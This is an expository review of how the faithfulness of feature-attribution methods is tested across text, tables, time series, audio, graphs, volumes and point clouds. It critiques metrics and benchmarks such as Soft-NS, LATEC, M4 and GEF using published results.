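| Text | Token or word | Delete, mask, or set its vector to zero | Some methods keep more words than others |
| Table | Column | Replace with the column's average | The altered row could not exist |
| Time series | Time step, or one variable at one step | Zero, noise or a local average | Neighbouring steps still hold the information |
| Audio | Waveform sample, spectrogram cell or separated sound | Silence or noise | The cut adds a sound of its own |
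| Graph | Edge, node or node feature | Delete the edge or set the feature to zero | The rest of the graph works differently |
| Volume | Voxel (a 3D pixel) or block of voxels | Black or noise | The hole has artificial surfaces |
| Point cloud | Point | Move it to the centre | The point is still there |

### Text: how many words does each method keep?

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model might split "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", so deleting only "un" leaves "watchable", which is mildly positive instead of negative. Adding up the scores of a word's tokens and removing the whole word is safer.

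Deleting a word also shifts every later word forward. Masking avoids this by replacing the word with a special token. BERT and similar models were trained on text containing such tokens, but generative models such as Llama were not. Even for BERT, a mask differs from a missing word, because BERT was trained to predict the hidden word from its context. Basu and Chakraborty's ICE results showed that the treatment of missing words can change which method looks better.

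Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that use the size of the scores. The tester scales the scores to between 0 and 1. For Soft-NS, each token's score is its probability of staying in the text, and for Soft-NC it is the probability of removal. Removing a token means setting its vector to zero. The tester then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, using the Hellinger distance:

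D = √(½ × Σ(√pᵢ − √p′ᵢ)²)

Here pᵢ is the original probability of token i and p′ᵢ is its probability after the change. If D₀ is the distance when every vector is zero,

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D after keeping high-scored tokens) / D₀

Soft-NC = D after removing high-scored tokens / D₀

Higher values are better for both metrics. But a method that gives everything a high attribution score keeps more of the text, which raises its Soft-NS even if those scores are uninformative. Huang and Chan (2026) measured this effect on film reviews with a Llama model in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*.

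| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second, ahead of every established method. Grad-ELLM, which came first, is Huang and Chan's own method and combines gradients with attention.

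Their corrected tests, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, make every method keep or remove the same expected share of the tokens, π. The tester raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals π:

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

where sᵢ is the score of token i and m is the number of tokens. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04 keep 45% of three tokens on average. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, which keep 60%. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. On the film reviews, random scores now had the lowest π-Soft-NS of nine methods, both on Llama and on a second model, Mistral.

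The correction preserves the order of the scores but changes their relative sizes, so the test no longer uses the method's original sizes. It also cannot raise a score of exactly zero, so a method that gives zero to half the tokens cannot reach a π above 0.5 with any positive α.

The results for π-Soft-NC are less clear. Grad-ELLM had the best average over five datasets on both models. On one model, it averaged 0.919, against 0.779 for random scores, but this result depends heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 there, while no method scored above 0.82 on any other dataset. (Values above 1 are possible because erasing part of a text can change the output more than erasing all of it.) Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would fall to fourth place, behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT. On the other model, it averaged 0.520, against 0.499 for random scores.

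Setting a token's vector to zero also changes how the model spreads its attention over the other tokens. Huang and Chan therefore offer a second version that freezes the attention weights at their original values. This isolates the effect of the token's content, but the model can't respond to the change as it normally would.

### Tables: rows that could not exist

In a table, the unit is usually a column, and the tester replaces its value with the column's average. Since columns are often correlated, this can create an impossible row. For example, replacing the age of a 62-year-old with an average of 35 might leave a 35-year-old with 40 years of work experience. Drawing the replacement from people with similar work experience would avoid the problem, but it would mostly restore an age near 62, which is the information the tester wanted to remove.

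Categories cause a related problem. Developers often use one-hot encoding, which turns a column such as marital status into several yes-or-no columns, one per category. A married person might have 0 for single, 1 for married and 0 for divorced. Setting only the 1 to zero leaves someone with no marital status, and setting it to the column's average might leave someone who is 0.5 married. A tester can avoid both problems by replacing all three values together with those of another person.

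*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets, using logistic regression and two types of tree ensemble. Feature ablation applies occlusion to tables by replacing a feature's value with that feature's average.

They used two tests of faithfulness. The faithfulness estimate replaces features and correlates the changes in the model's output with the features' attribution scores. Selectivity replaces features in order of their attribution scores, as deletion does for pixels. The table gives the averages for models with an F1 score of 75 to 80%, on rows that all three models classified correctly.

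| Test | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | 0.284 | 0.344 | 0.944 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.505 | 0.528 | 0.503 |

Feature ablation has a huge lead on the faithfulness estimate and almost none on selectivity. Pereira and colleagues suggest that it does so well on the faithfulness estimate because the method and the test alter features in a similar way. The same effect gave occlusion a perfect infidelity score in the four-feature example. Pereira and colleagues consider selectivity the fairer test of feature ablation, although it hardly separates the three methods.

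LIME and Kernel SHAP may also have used too few samples. Each fitted its linear model to only 200 altered rows, while the datasets had 93 features on average and one had 1,776. When there are more features than altered rows, the rows cannot determine all the coefficients. The methods' low scores may therefore be due more to these settings than to the methods themselves.

To run selectivity, Pereira and colleagues reshaped each row so that the software would read it as an image with one pixel per feature. This is harmless because selectivity doesn't use pixel positions. The same reshaping would not work for a test that removes square patches, because neighbouring columns in a table may be unrelated.

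### Time series: the neighbours know

Consecutive readings from a sensor are usually similar. If a tester removes one reading from a heartbeat, the readings on either side still show the beat, so the model's output may hardly change even if the model relied on the removed reading. This is the same redundancy problem as in the four-feature example, but it occurs throughout the series. Removing longer stretches helps, but then the test can't show which reading within the stretch mattered.

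Many series also record several variables, so an attribution has to identify both the right time and the right variable. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested this on 70 synthetic datasets, most with 50 variables and 50 time steps. They filled each series with noise, then added a constant to a known block of cells (each cell being one variable at one time step) for one class and subtracted it for the other. To remove a cell, they replaced its value with a new draw from the noise distribution, so the altered series still looked like noise the model had seen.

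Most methods found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every variable at those steps. For an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, removing the highest-scored cells lowered accuracy about as fast as removing random ones. The methods whose removals lowered accuracy fastest usually had the worst precision and recall against the known block. A method with poor recall can still be faithful, since the model may need only part of the block. Poor precision is harder to reconcile with faithfulness, because the cells outside the block held no information about the class.

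Ismail and colleagues proposed a remedy that works with any attribution method. It hides one time step at a time and measures how much the attribution changes. At the steps with a large effect, it does the same for each variable, then multiplies the two results to get the final score. This improved the attribution maps substantially. But Integrated Gradients with this addition is a new method, so its results can't be credited to ordinary Integrated Gradients.

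Turbé and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise to series during training so that corrupted steps would not be unfamiliar inputs to their classifiers. This makes the test more trustworthy for those classifiers, but it does not help someone explaining a model trained without noise. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) leaves out the training noise and uses four kinds of replacement to check whether the measures remain stable.

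Turbé and colleagues average their measures over a whole dataset. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) recommends instead plotting the drop in the model's score for each series, because an average can hide the fact that a method works for some series and fails for others.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case of this in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*. They measured the average gap between the curves for the two removal orders. On FordA, a two-class dataset, occlusion had a gap of 0.205 when zeros replaced the removed steps. Subtracting a penalty equal to half the difference between the averages for the two classes reduced this to −0.001.

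When both classes have the same number of series, subtracting this penalty leaves the lower of the two class averages. The gap was therefore about 0.41 for one class and zero for the other. Baer and colleagues suspect that the classifier associates the replacement value with one class. If a flat line looks like class 0 to the classifier, flattening parts of a class 0 series only reinforces the prediction, however good the attribution is.

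The overall average then depends on the mix of classes. With the same model and attributions, it would be 0.37 if 90% of the test series came from the responsive class and 0.04 if only 10% did. Reporting each class separately avoids this. The penalty is less convincing as a measure of quality because it assumes a good attribution should do equally well on both classes. If a model predicts "no fault" because it finds no sign of a fault, there may be nothing to remove.

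A follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025), used noisy series of 150 steps with a pattern planted at a random place. The classes differed only in the height or the length of the pattern. The attributions covered the pattern better for class 1 in seven of eight datasets, but they did better on the removal test for class 0 in six of eight. For individual series, the average correlations between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

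This doesn't show which measure is wrong. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that a network may use only the points where the series changes, in which case a faithful attribution would leave out most of the pattern.

Forecasting adds another complication because the model outputs a number, so masking inputs can't change a predicted class. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, trained one network on 174,685 series of grocery sales and tested its attributions on 30 randomly chosen series. He masked past days in order of importance, measured how far the forecast moved, and compared this with masking in random order. The average gap between the curves for the two orders was 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion, both statistically significant.

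The random control is a strength, since it shows that the ranking contains information about the model. But it is easy to beat, because masking randomly scattered days leaves their neighbours in place, much as masking scattered pixels left most of the bird visible in Song and colleagues' experiment. Masking the most recent days first would be a stricter control, because forecasts often depend on recent sales and this order needs no attribution method.

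The gaps also varied widely between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44. If the gaps were normally distributed, the attribution would have done worse than random on nearly a fifth of the series in the deletion test and about a quarter in the insertion test.

The test does not seem to cover Kechyn's main method, which reveals named groups of inputs, such as trend and promotions, in a fixed order and credits each group with the resulting change in the forecast. The ranking in the test appears to come from SHAP scores for single positions instead. The groups' contributions always add up to the forecast, but they depend on the order. In the loan model with the bonus, revealing income first gives income 8 points and time in the job 11, while the reverse order gives income 16 and time in the job 3.

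### Audio: samples, frequencies or sounds

An audio recording may contain 16,000 samples per second, and one sample means little by itself. A 440-hertz tone takes about 36 samples per cycle and crosses zero twice in each cycle. Setting a sample at a crossing to zero changes nothing, although that sample is as much a part of the tone as any other. Silencing a longer stretch removes the tone but can create an abrupt edge, which sounds like a click and adds many new frequencies.

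A spectrogram divides the recording by time and frequency, so a steady tone fills one narrow band instead of every sample. A click takes up few samples but covers a wide range of frequencies. The choice between samples and spectrogram cells therefore affects which sounds an attribution can describe compactly. Erasing cells may also produce a spectrogram that no recording could have, because spectrograms are usually computed from overlapping stretches of sound, which makes neighbouring cells constrain each other.

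Rankings of attribution methods may differ between waveforms and spectrograms. In Hsieh and colleagues' tests, the best method on waveforms was never the best on spectrograms.

A third option is to split the recording into sounds that people can recognise, such as a voice and a piano, and score each one. Removing the piano then leaves a fairly natural recording, if the separation is clean. People can also listen to the highest-scored sound and judge whether it seems a sensible reason for the prediction, but this tests plausibility, not faithfulness.

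### Graphs: deleting an edge changes the rest

A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers and updates it, layer by layer, using the numbers of the node's neighbours. An explanation is usually a subgraph made up of the edges and nodes that mattered. Deleting an edge hides information, but it can also change how much the remaining neighbours count. If a node averages over three neighbours and loses one, each of the other two counts for a half instead of a third. In a molecule, deleting a bond may also leave a structure that cannot exist.

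*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that the common tests differ mainly in which edits they allow. One sufficiency test sets all features outside the explanation to zero, another also deletes all edges there, and a third deletes a random selection of those edges. The paper also proves that, for some models and graphs, changing the allowed edits can move an explanation's score across the whole scale.

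They also measured sufficiency for three networks that choose a subgraph as part of making a prediction. The table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Graphs and allowed changes | LECI | GSAT | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar graphs, delete edges | 82 | 84 | 73 |
| Familiar graphs, delete edges or swap in part of another graph | 81 | 78 | 65 |
| Unfamiliar graphs, delete edges | 88 | 79 | 86 |
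| Unfamiliar graphs, delete edges or swap in part of another graph | 83 | 76 | 85 |

On both kinds of graph, first place depends on which edits are allowed. But the top scores are close, and results varied by up to 9 points between training runs, so these reversals are weak evidence, and the proof is stronger.

Common tests of necessity have a more definite flaw, which is that they don't penalize useless edges in an explanation. Suppose a graph neural network has one layer, so that only a node's direct neighbours can affect its predicted label, and the node sits at the end of a long chain. A perfect explanation contains only the edge to the node's one neighbour. An explanation containing the whole chain is worse but gets the same score, because deleting either explanation cuts the node off from that neighbour.

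Azzolin and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of edges, based on the average size of the graphs in the dataset. Deleting one edge at random always removes the important edge from the perfect explanation, but has only a one-in-ten chance of removing it from a chain of ten. They compared explanations containing the top 30% and the top 90% of the edges. The older test gave scores of 18 and 21, slightly favouring the larger explanation, while theirs gave 54 and 34.

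Known answers are also less reliable on graphs than they seem. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) lists the way researchers generate synthetic graphs among three common pitfalls. In a typical benchmark, researchers attach a "house" of five nodes, a square with a triangle on top, to a random graph and treat the whole house as the correct explanation. If triangles are rare elsewhere in the graph, a network could recognise the house from the triangle alone. A faithful attribution would then highlight only the triangle and score lower for omitting the rest of the house.

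*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* argues that comparing attributions to a ground truth can be wrong, and its experiments include tasks on infections, communities and negative evidence. An infection task can have more than one correct answer. Suppose a node's label is its distance to the nearest infected node, and two infected nodes are equally close. The path to either one is enough to determine the label, so an answer key that lists only one path would penalise an attribution for naming the other.

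### Volumes and point clouds: what LATEC had to change

A volume, such as a CT scan, is a three-dimensional grid, so most image methods need only an extra dimension. A point cloud is an unordered list of positions on an object's surface, with no grid. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) adapts attribution methods and tests to both for LATEC, a benchmark that also covers images.

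| Step | Images | Volumes | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual way to remove a feature | Set to black | Set to black | Move to the centre |
| Unit for LIME and Kernel SHAP | Square of 16 × 16 pixels | Block of 7 × 7 × 7 voxels | One point |
| Starting input for insertion | Blurred copy | Gaussian noise | Gaussian noise |
| Fill for ROAD | Noisy average of neighbours | Gaussian noise | Gaussian noise |
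| Regions for tests that remove segments | Superpixels | 3D superpixels | 16 clusters of points |
| Enlarging attention maps | Interpolation on the grid | Interpolation on the grid | Interpolation from the nearest points |

The networks take a fixed number of points, usually 1,024, so Klein and colleagues could not delete a point. Instead, they moved it to the coordinates (0, 0, 0), which they compare to using black in an image. They saw no sign that the result was out-of-distribution.

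The centre is probably not equally neutral for every object and network. The centre of an aeroplane lies inside its body, but the centre of a cup is empty space, where a new point could act as evidence. PointNet, one of the three architectures in LATEC, keeps only the largest value of each internal feature over all points, so a hundred points at the centre have the same effect as one. The other two, DGCNN and a transformer, also use each point's nearest neighbours, so points that accumulate at the centre form a neighbourhood of their own.

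Occlusion hides a patch of 50 × 50 pixels in an image, but moves a single point in a point cloud. Moving one point often doesn't change PointNet's output, because most points don't supply the largest value of any feature. Many points may therefore score zero even though together they define the shape.

Pixel flipping and deletion are nearly the same test on images but differ on point clouds. LATEC's version of deletion removes whole points, while its pixel flipping changes single coordinates. Setting only a point's height to zero moves the point onto a horizontal plane through the centre rather than removing it.

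The 16 clusters replace superpixels in a test that removes one segment at a time. Klein and colleagues chose 16 by looking at examples. Superpixels group pixels by colour as well as position, so their boundaries often follow the edges of objects. Clusters based on position alone may combine the base of an aeroplane's wing with part of its body.

Attention maps needed the most elaborate change. The point-cloud transformer repeatedly downsamples its points, so its last layers have attention values for only some of them. Klein and colleagues recorded which points remained after each step, then interpolated values for all 1,024 from the nearest remaining points. The order of neighbouring points in the final ranking therefore depends largely on the interpolation rather than the network.

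LRP required changes to some of the models. In the convolutional networks they trained, Klein and colleagues used ReLU in place of activation functions that can give negative outputs. For the transformers, they kept the original activation functions and used a different LRP rule, adding custom rules for the parts that gather neighbouring points. CAM methods were harder to adapt to point clouds, so the team left them out.

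Shanklin and colleagues' three choices help to decide whether a test changed in this way is still the same test. LATEC's version of deletion keeps the original way of assessing each output and combining the results, but it changes the comparisons. It measures how a classifier responds when part of an image goes dark, or when part of a point cloud's surface collapses into the middle. These scores describe different behaviour, so they can't be compared between images and point clouds.

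The 3D version changes ROAD more fundamentally. ROAD depends on a fill that blends in with its surroundings, but the 3D version uses Gaussian noise, which doesn't depend on the surroundings. This makes it closer to ordinary removal with a noisy replacement. It may still be a useful test, but the evidence that ROAD gives consistent rankings on CIFAR-10 does not apply to it.

Klein and colleagues tested their adaptations for coherence, which can catch programming errors but can't show that a test still ranks methods correctly. When a test barely distinguished between attribution methods, they also tuned some settings before analysing the rankings. Tuning first reduces the risk of favouring a particular method, but a test that separates methods more clearly isn't necessarily more accurate.

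Some checks used on images would also work on 3D data. A tester could move all 1,024 points to the centre and see whether the network still confidently predicts a class, as Picard and colleagues did with images made only of replacement pixels. A stronger check would be to assign random labels and plant a shape that the network must use to predict them. The tester would then have a known answer to compare with the adapted test's ranking.

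## Benchmarks that cover several data types

The best-ranked attribution method can change with the network, the replacement value and the metric, so a ranking from one setting does not reliably predict the ranking in another. Several teams have therefore evaluated many methods with many metrics on more than one data type, to see which results are consistent across settings.

### M4: shared metrics for images and text

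*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tests attribution methods on nine image classifiers and on five language models that judge whether a film review is positive. The image classifiers are five convolutional networks and four vision transformers, tested on 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

Li and colleagues sort faithfulness metrics into three groups by what each uses as the correct answer. The first group, which uses none, contains infidelity, AOPC and the gap between the curves for the two removal orders. The second group uses a "pseudo ground truth", the average of a method's maps for many different models. The method's score for one model is the cosine similarity between its map for that model and this average. The third group uses a planted answer. They add patches to training images and change the labels so that only the patches lead to the right prediction.

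The consensus metric is seriously flawed because it rewards methods whose maps don't depend on the model, which is the behaviour randomisation checks are meant to catch. An edge detector produces the same map for every model, so each of its maps equals the average and gets a perfect score of 1. The metric also penalises a faithful method when two models rely on different parts of an image.

The table shows the results for one network, ResNet-50. The random scores are a control.

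| Attribution | AOPC (higher is better) | Gap between curves (higher) | Consensus (higher) | Infidelity (lower) | Planted patch (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 | – | 3.015 | 0.078 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |

Grad-CAM is barely better than random scores on AOPC, probably because removing scattered pixels disrupts the network no matter which pixels are removed. It ranks first on the gap between the curves, where this disruption largely cancels out.

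Li and colleagues rank the methods overall by standardising each metric within each model (subtracting the average over the methods and dividing by the standard deviation) and adding up the five results, with the sign of infidelity reversed. Standardising makes the scales comparable, but it also gives a negligible difference the same weight as a large one. All three methods find the planted patch almost perfectly, yet the difference of 0.002 between them adds about 1.2 points to Grad-CAM's total and subtracts about 1.2 from SmoothGrad's. Grad-CAM comes first on ResNet-50 with a total of 1.2. Without the planted-patch metric, SmoothGrad would be first with about 0.5 and Grad-CAM would have about 0.

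Li and colleagues also measured how the metrics correlate. Consensus correlated most strongly with infidelity (−0.59, where a negative value means agreement) and with the gap between the curves (0.58). Li and colleagues suggest that these three metrics could replace one another. But they calculated the correlations across all combinations of method and model. As Edin and colleagues showed for AOPC, some models get better raw scores than others even when the attributions are equally faithful, so part of the correlation may come from differences between the models.

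No method was best for every model. Integrated Gradients came first on three convolutional networks, and SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM on one each. BT, which approximates a transformer's internal computations, came first on all four vision transformers. Three of M4's authors had helped develop it. Of the five language models, BT came first on only one, and Integrated Gradients and LIME on two each. SmoothGrad came last on all five, and Li and colleagues think this may be because it is hard to choose how much noise to add to word vectors.

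M4's results make it hard to tell how well a ranking transfers from images to text. Li and colleagues left LIME out of the image ranking because it depends on super-pixels there, and they report Grad-CAM only for convolutional networks. For text, their results for individual metrics cover only AOPC, the gap and consensus. One comparison possible on both data types is between SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on transformers. SmoothGrad did better on three of the four vision transformers but worse on every language model.

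### LATEC: turning 378,000 scores into ranks

LATEC, by Klein and colleagues, covers far more methods and metrics, but only for computer vision. They considered it infeasible to compare vision with language on a large scale, because language has its own methods and metrics.

LATEC has 17 methods, of which 14 are general attribution methods and three are attention maps that run only on transformers. Of its 20 metrics, 11 measure faithfulness, six measure robustness (whether the map stays the same after small changes to the input) and three measure complexity (whether the map is concise). Each data type has three datasets:

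| | Images | Volumes | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | ImageNet, retina scans, satellite photographs | Scans of adrenal glands, organs and blood vessels | Faces and two sets of everyday objects |
| Networks | ResNet-50, EfficientNet, DeiT | 3D ResNet-18, 3D EfficientNet, Simple3DFormer | PointNet, DGCNN, Point Cloud Transformer |

The third network in each column is a transformer. On images, Klein and colleagues tested 14 methods on each of the two convolutional networks and 17 on the transformer, for a total of 45 network-method pairs. With three datasets and 20 metrics, that gives 2,700 combinations. Volumes also have 2,700, but point clouds have 2,160 because the three CAM methods were left out. The total is 7,560 combinations, or 378,000 scores with 50 inputs per dataset.

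Fifty inputs is a small sample for some of the metrics. Klein and colleagues' sufficiency metric, which differs from the ERASER test of the same name, checks whether inputs with similar maps get the same predicted label. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so 50 photographs will rarely include several with the same one. Klein and colleagues note this problem but still give the metric as much weight as any other in the ranking.

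They turn the scores into ranks in four steps:

1. For each method, metric, dataset and network, take the median of the standardised scores over the 50 inputs.
2. Average these medians over the datasets and networks of one data type.
3. Rank the methods separately on each metric.
4. Report the mean of a method's ranks over the faithfulness metrics, along with the median and the standard deviation.

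Ranking prevents a metric with very large values from dominating the average, and the standard deviation of the ranks shows how much the metrics disagree. On point clouds, for example, Expected Gradients and raw attention both have a mean faithfulness rank of 8.0 out of 14. Raw attention is in the top three on five metrics and in 11th place or lower on the other six. The ranks of Expected Gradients vary less, with a standard deviation of 3.2 against 5.4 for raw attention. A mean rank of 8 describes neither method well and is particularly misleading for raw attention.

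To make the methods comparable, Klein and colleagues also changed the maps before evaluating them. They kept only positive attribution scores, because CAM methods don't produce negative ones, and rescaled each map. As a result, methods got no credit for correctly finding evidence against a class, and infidelity no longer tested the original sizes of the scores.

### How often the metrics agree

If 11 metrics all measured the same property well, they should give a method similar ranks. Klein and colleagues tested this with Levene's test, which compares the spread of two sets of numbers. For each method, dataset and network, they tested whether the ranks from different metrics varied significantly less than random ranks would. With n methods, random ranks have a variance of

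(n² − 1)/12

For 17 methods this is 24, a standard deviation of 4.9 places.

On images, the metrics agreed more than expected by chance in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for Occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a gradient-free version of Grad-CAM).

This figure averages the results for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, weighted by the number of metrics in each group. The complexity metrics almost always agreed, which raised the average. For Occlusion, the faithfulness metrics never agreed significantly more than chance.

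But failing the test doesn't prove that the metrics rank a method at random. Each test on faithfulness uses at most 11 ranks, so it can easily miss moderate agreement. Klein and colleagues also used a lenient threshold that about one test in ten would pass by chance. The safest reading is that a researcher who picks one or two metrics for a method such as Occlusion could report almost any rank for it.

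They recommend using many different metrics, which helps only if the metrics measure different things. Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion gave similar rankings, as did two metrics that correlate attribution scores with changes in output. ROAD correlated negatively with both groups. In an average over all 11 metrics, pixel flipping, insertion and deletion together count three times as much as ROAD. Even if ROAD correctly accounts for the damage from unnatural inputs, the other metrics will outweigh it.

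### The ranking changes with the data type

The next table gives the faithfulness ranks of selected methods, separately for the two networks that Klein and colleagues class as convolutional and for the transformer. A rank that includes a half indicates a tie.

| Method | Images, convolutional | Images, transformer | Volumes, convolutional | Volumes, transformer | Points, convolutional | Points, transformer |
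|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | 6.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| LIME | 14 | 16.5 | 9.5 | 15 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 9.5 | 14 | 16.5 | – | – |
| Score-CAM | 5 | 6.5 | 8 | 11 | – | – |
| *Methods ranked* | *14* | *17* | *14* | *17* | *11* | *14* |

LIME ranks at the bottom on images but near the top on point clouds. Klein and colleagues attribute this to the lower dimension of point clouds, and advise against LIME for high-dimensional data. But LIME's poor result on images may show only that they gave it too few samples. They used ten altered inputs per explanation, which is nowhere near enough to estimate the effects of the 196 squares that LIME had to score in a 224 × 224 pixel photograph.

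This makes LIME's success on point clouds more puzzling, because it had to score 1,024 separate points there, also from ten runs. Klein and colleagues also fitted LIME differently, using lasso regression, which sets many scores to exactly zero, for images and volumes, and ridge regression, which generally doesn't, for point clouds. The change in LIME's rank therefore combines the effects of data type, unit of attribution and regression. It could also mean that several of the metrics can't distinguish a good ranking of points from a very noisy one.

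The CAM methods do worse on volumes than on images, and on convolutional networks Grad-CAM falls from third place to last. Klein and colleagues observed that the maps for volumes were coarser and more "blocky", which they attributed to less accurate internal features and the enlargement of the maps. Part of the blockiness must come from their adaptation, since they enlarged the volume maps by copying the nearest value instead of blending neighbouring ones. A smoother enlargement might reverse some of the drop in ranking, but probably not all.

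Within one data type, Klein and colleagues found that rankings mostly carried over between datasets and networks, whereas Duan and colleagues had found that they mostly didn't. The two results are compatible because Klein and colleagues first averaged over many metrics, which evens out much of the variation that Duan and colleagues measured. Someone who runs a single metric on a new network should expect results closer to those of Duan and colleagues.

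LATEC also did not reproduce the large gains that VarGrad had shown in ROAR. Klein and colleagues applied VarGrad to five methods and saw no substantial improvement in faithfulness. This difference fits the evidence that ROAR favours compact regions.

### Expected Gradients is not consistently near the top

LATEC's best-known result is that Expected Gradients "consistently" ranks among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness. This version of Integrated Gradients averages over several sampled replacement inputs, so the user doesn't have to pick one. None of the 18 earlier studies that Klein and colleagues reviewed had tested it.

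The claim holds for images, where Expected Gradients ranked first on faithfulness for both kinds of network, and fairly well for volumes. It fails for point clouds, where Expected Gradients had a mean faithfulness rank of 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the 7.5 expected by chance. Seven methods did better, led by LIME (5.2), guided backpropagation (5.3) and DeepLIFT (5.8). On PointNet and DGCNN, Expected Gradients came last of 11. Its mean robustness rank on point clouds was average, at 7.5.

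Even on point clouds, the result depends on the metric. Expected Gradients came second on deletion and third on insertion, so those two metrics alone would have confirmed the headline result. But it came 11th on faithfulness correlation and 13th on another metric that correlates scores with changes in output.

Klein and colleagues recommend starting with Expected Gradients in various situations, especially when it is hard to choose a replacement value. This advice is sound for images and reasonable for volumes, but their own results give no reason to prefer the method for point clouds.

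### A single evaluator for text, images and tables

In *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) propose one evaluator, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF), instead of adapting a long list of metrics to every data type. They tested it on language, vision and tabular tasks. They also applied it to explanations that LATEC and M4 don't cover, including some written by large language models and some from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler features.

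GEF's developers argue that existing tests ignore the geometry that a model has learned. Noise that changes the pixels of two photographs equally may leave the model's output for one unchanged but flip the label of the other, if that photograph is near the boundary between two classes. According to the University of Potsdam's *Explaining4.0*, a report on the project that produced GEF, the evaluator uses differential geometry to correct simplifying assumptions, such as that a model is linear or that perturbations have a constant effect. A faster version, Fast-GEF, makes the evaluator practical across data types.

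A common evaluator would remove one source of confusion, since a method's scores on text and images would come from the same calculation. But Hedström and colleagues also hope to eliminate the need for task-specific evaluations, which seems too ambitious. Better geometry can't resolve the conflicts that Shanklin and colleagues found between criteria, because those conflicts arise even without measurement error.

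*DeepFaith* (2025) shows another risk of relying on a fixed set of metrics. It compares methods by their average rank on ten faithfulness metrics, over 12 tasks with images, text and tables. One of these methods is new and learns from existing explanations, after a filter based on ten faithfulness metrics has removed the worst of them. A good rank for that method may mainly show that it has learned to satisfy the metrics.

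### From ImageNet to medical scans

A ranking of methods might not transfer even when the data type stays the same. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 methods on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images, using a ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT-Base) and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP's image network has the same architecture as ViT-Base, so comparing the two shows the effect of training.

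They averaged each method's ranks over six metrics: insertion, deletion, infidelity, two metrics that restore the highest-scored regions of a blurred image, and sensitivity to small changes in the input. The averages therefore mix faithfulness with stability. The table shows some of these averages for ImageNet and for three sets of CT images (lower is better).

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CT | ViT-Base, ImageNet | ViT-Base, CT | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, CT |
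|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2.67 | 7.78 | 2.17 | 4.00 | 6.17 | 4.22 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.50 | 5.78 | 4.50 | 7.33 | 2.83 | 7.56 |
| Occlusion | 4.00 | 6.67 | 6.17 | 6.67 | 5.33 | 4.44 |
| Gradient | 8.50 | 4.83 | 7.00 | 5.44 | 5.83 | 4.50 |
| Random-direction control | 10.33 | 6.50 | 10.17 | 6.44 | 8.83 | 5.72 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best average of all 11 methods on ImageNet and the worst on CT. Across all datasets, SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and Occlusion on CLIP. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that users should choose a method for their architecture and image type, and provide a guide for doing so.

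As a control, Kowsar and colleagues included a version of Integrated Gradients that follows random paths, which was meant to set a lower bound. It came last for all three models on ImageNet, as expected, but it beat both Grad-CAM and Occlusion on CT with ResNet-50. This suggests a more cautious conclusion.

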